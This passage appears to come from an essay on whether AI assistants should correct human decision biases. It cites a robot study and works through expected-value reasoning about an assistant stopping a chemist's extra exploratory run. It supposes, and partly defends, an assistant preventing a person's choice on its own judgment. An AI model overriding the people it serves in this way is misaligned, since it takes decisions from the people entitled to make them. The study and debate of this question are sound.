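The robot recovered only 12% of what the person had lost through the bias when the risky option was better. When the safe option was better, the person's caution helped, and the robot removed about 40% of that advantage. The gain and the loss were nearly the same size in absolute terms, though Koller and colleagues report that only the loss was statistically significant. So an assistant can do harm by correcting a bias that suits the task, even if its model of the bias is right.

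The model may also leave out a person's reason for exploring. A chemist who repeats a failed run may have noticed a leaking seal, or may want the result for next month's project. The assistant would treat the repeat as a poor choice and, if it could, prevent it.

The choice between the known and untried options shows how sure the assistant should be before it steps in. Suppose the chemist is about to try the untried option, and the assistant believes that three tries are left, but the chemist may know of a fourth. Stopping the chemist gains 0.017 if three tries are left but loses 0.033 if there are four. The assistant should therefore step in only if it is more than two-thirds sure that three tries are left.

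Defenders of correction can reply that an assistant can point out that three tries remain and still let the chemist decide. The chemist will change course if they had miscounted, or carry on if they know of a fourth try. As a similar safeguard, Edwards's design let a commander veto the computer's conclusions if they were plainly absurd.

This reply doesn't work for a chemist who simply has a large exploration weight, since they would ignore the reminder. The assistant then has to tolerate some excessive exploration or risk overriding a good reason for it. Tolerating it does little harm when three tries are left but far more on the last try, when the assistant has a much stronger case for asking the chemist why they want to explore.
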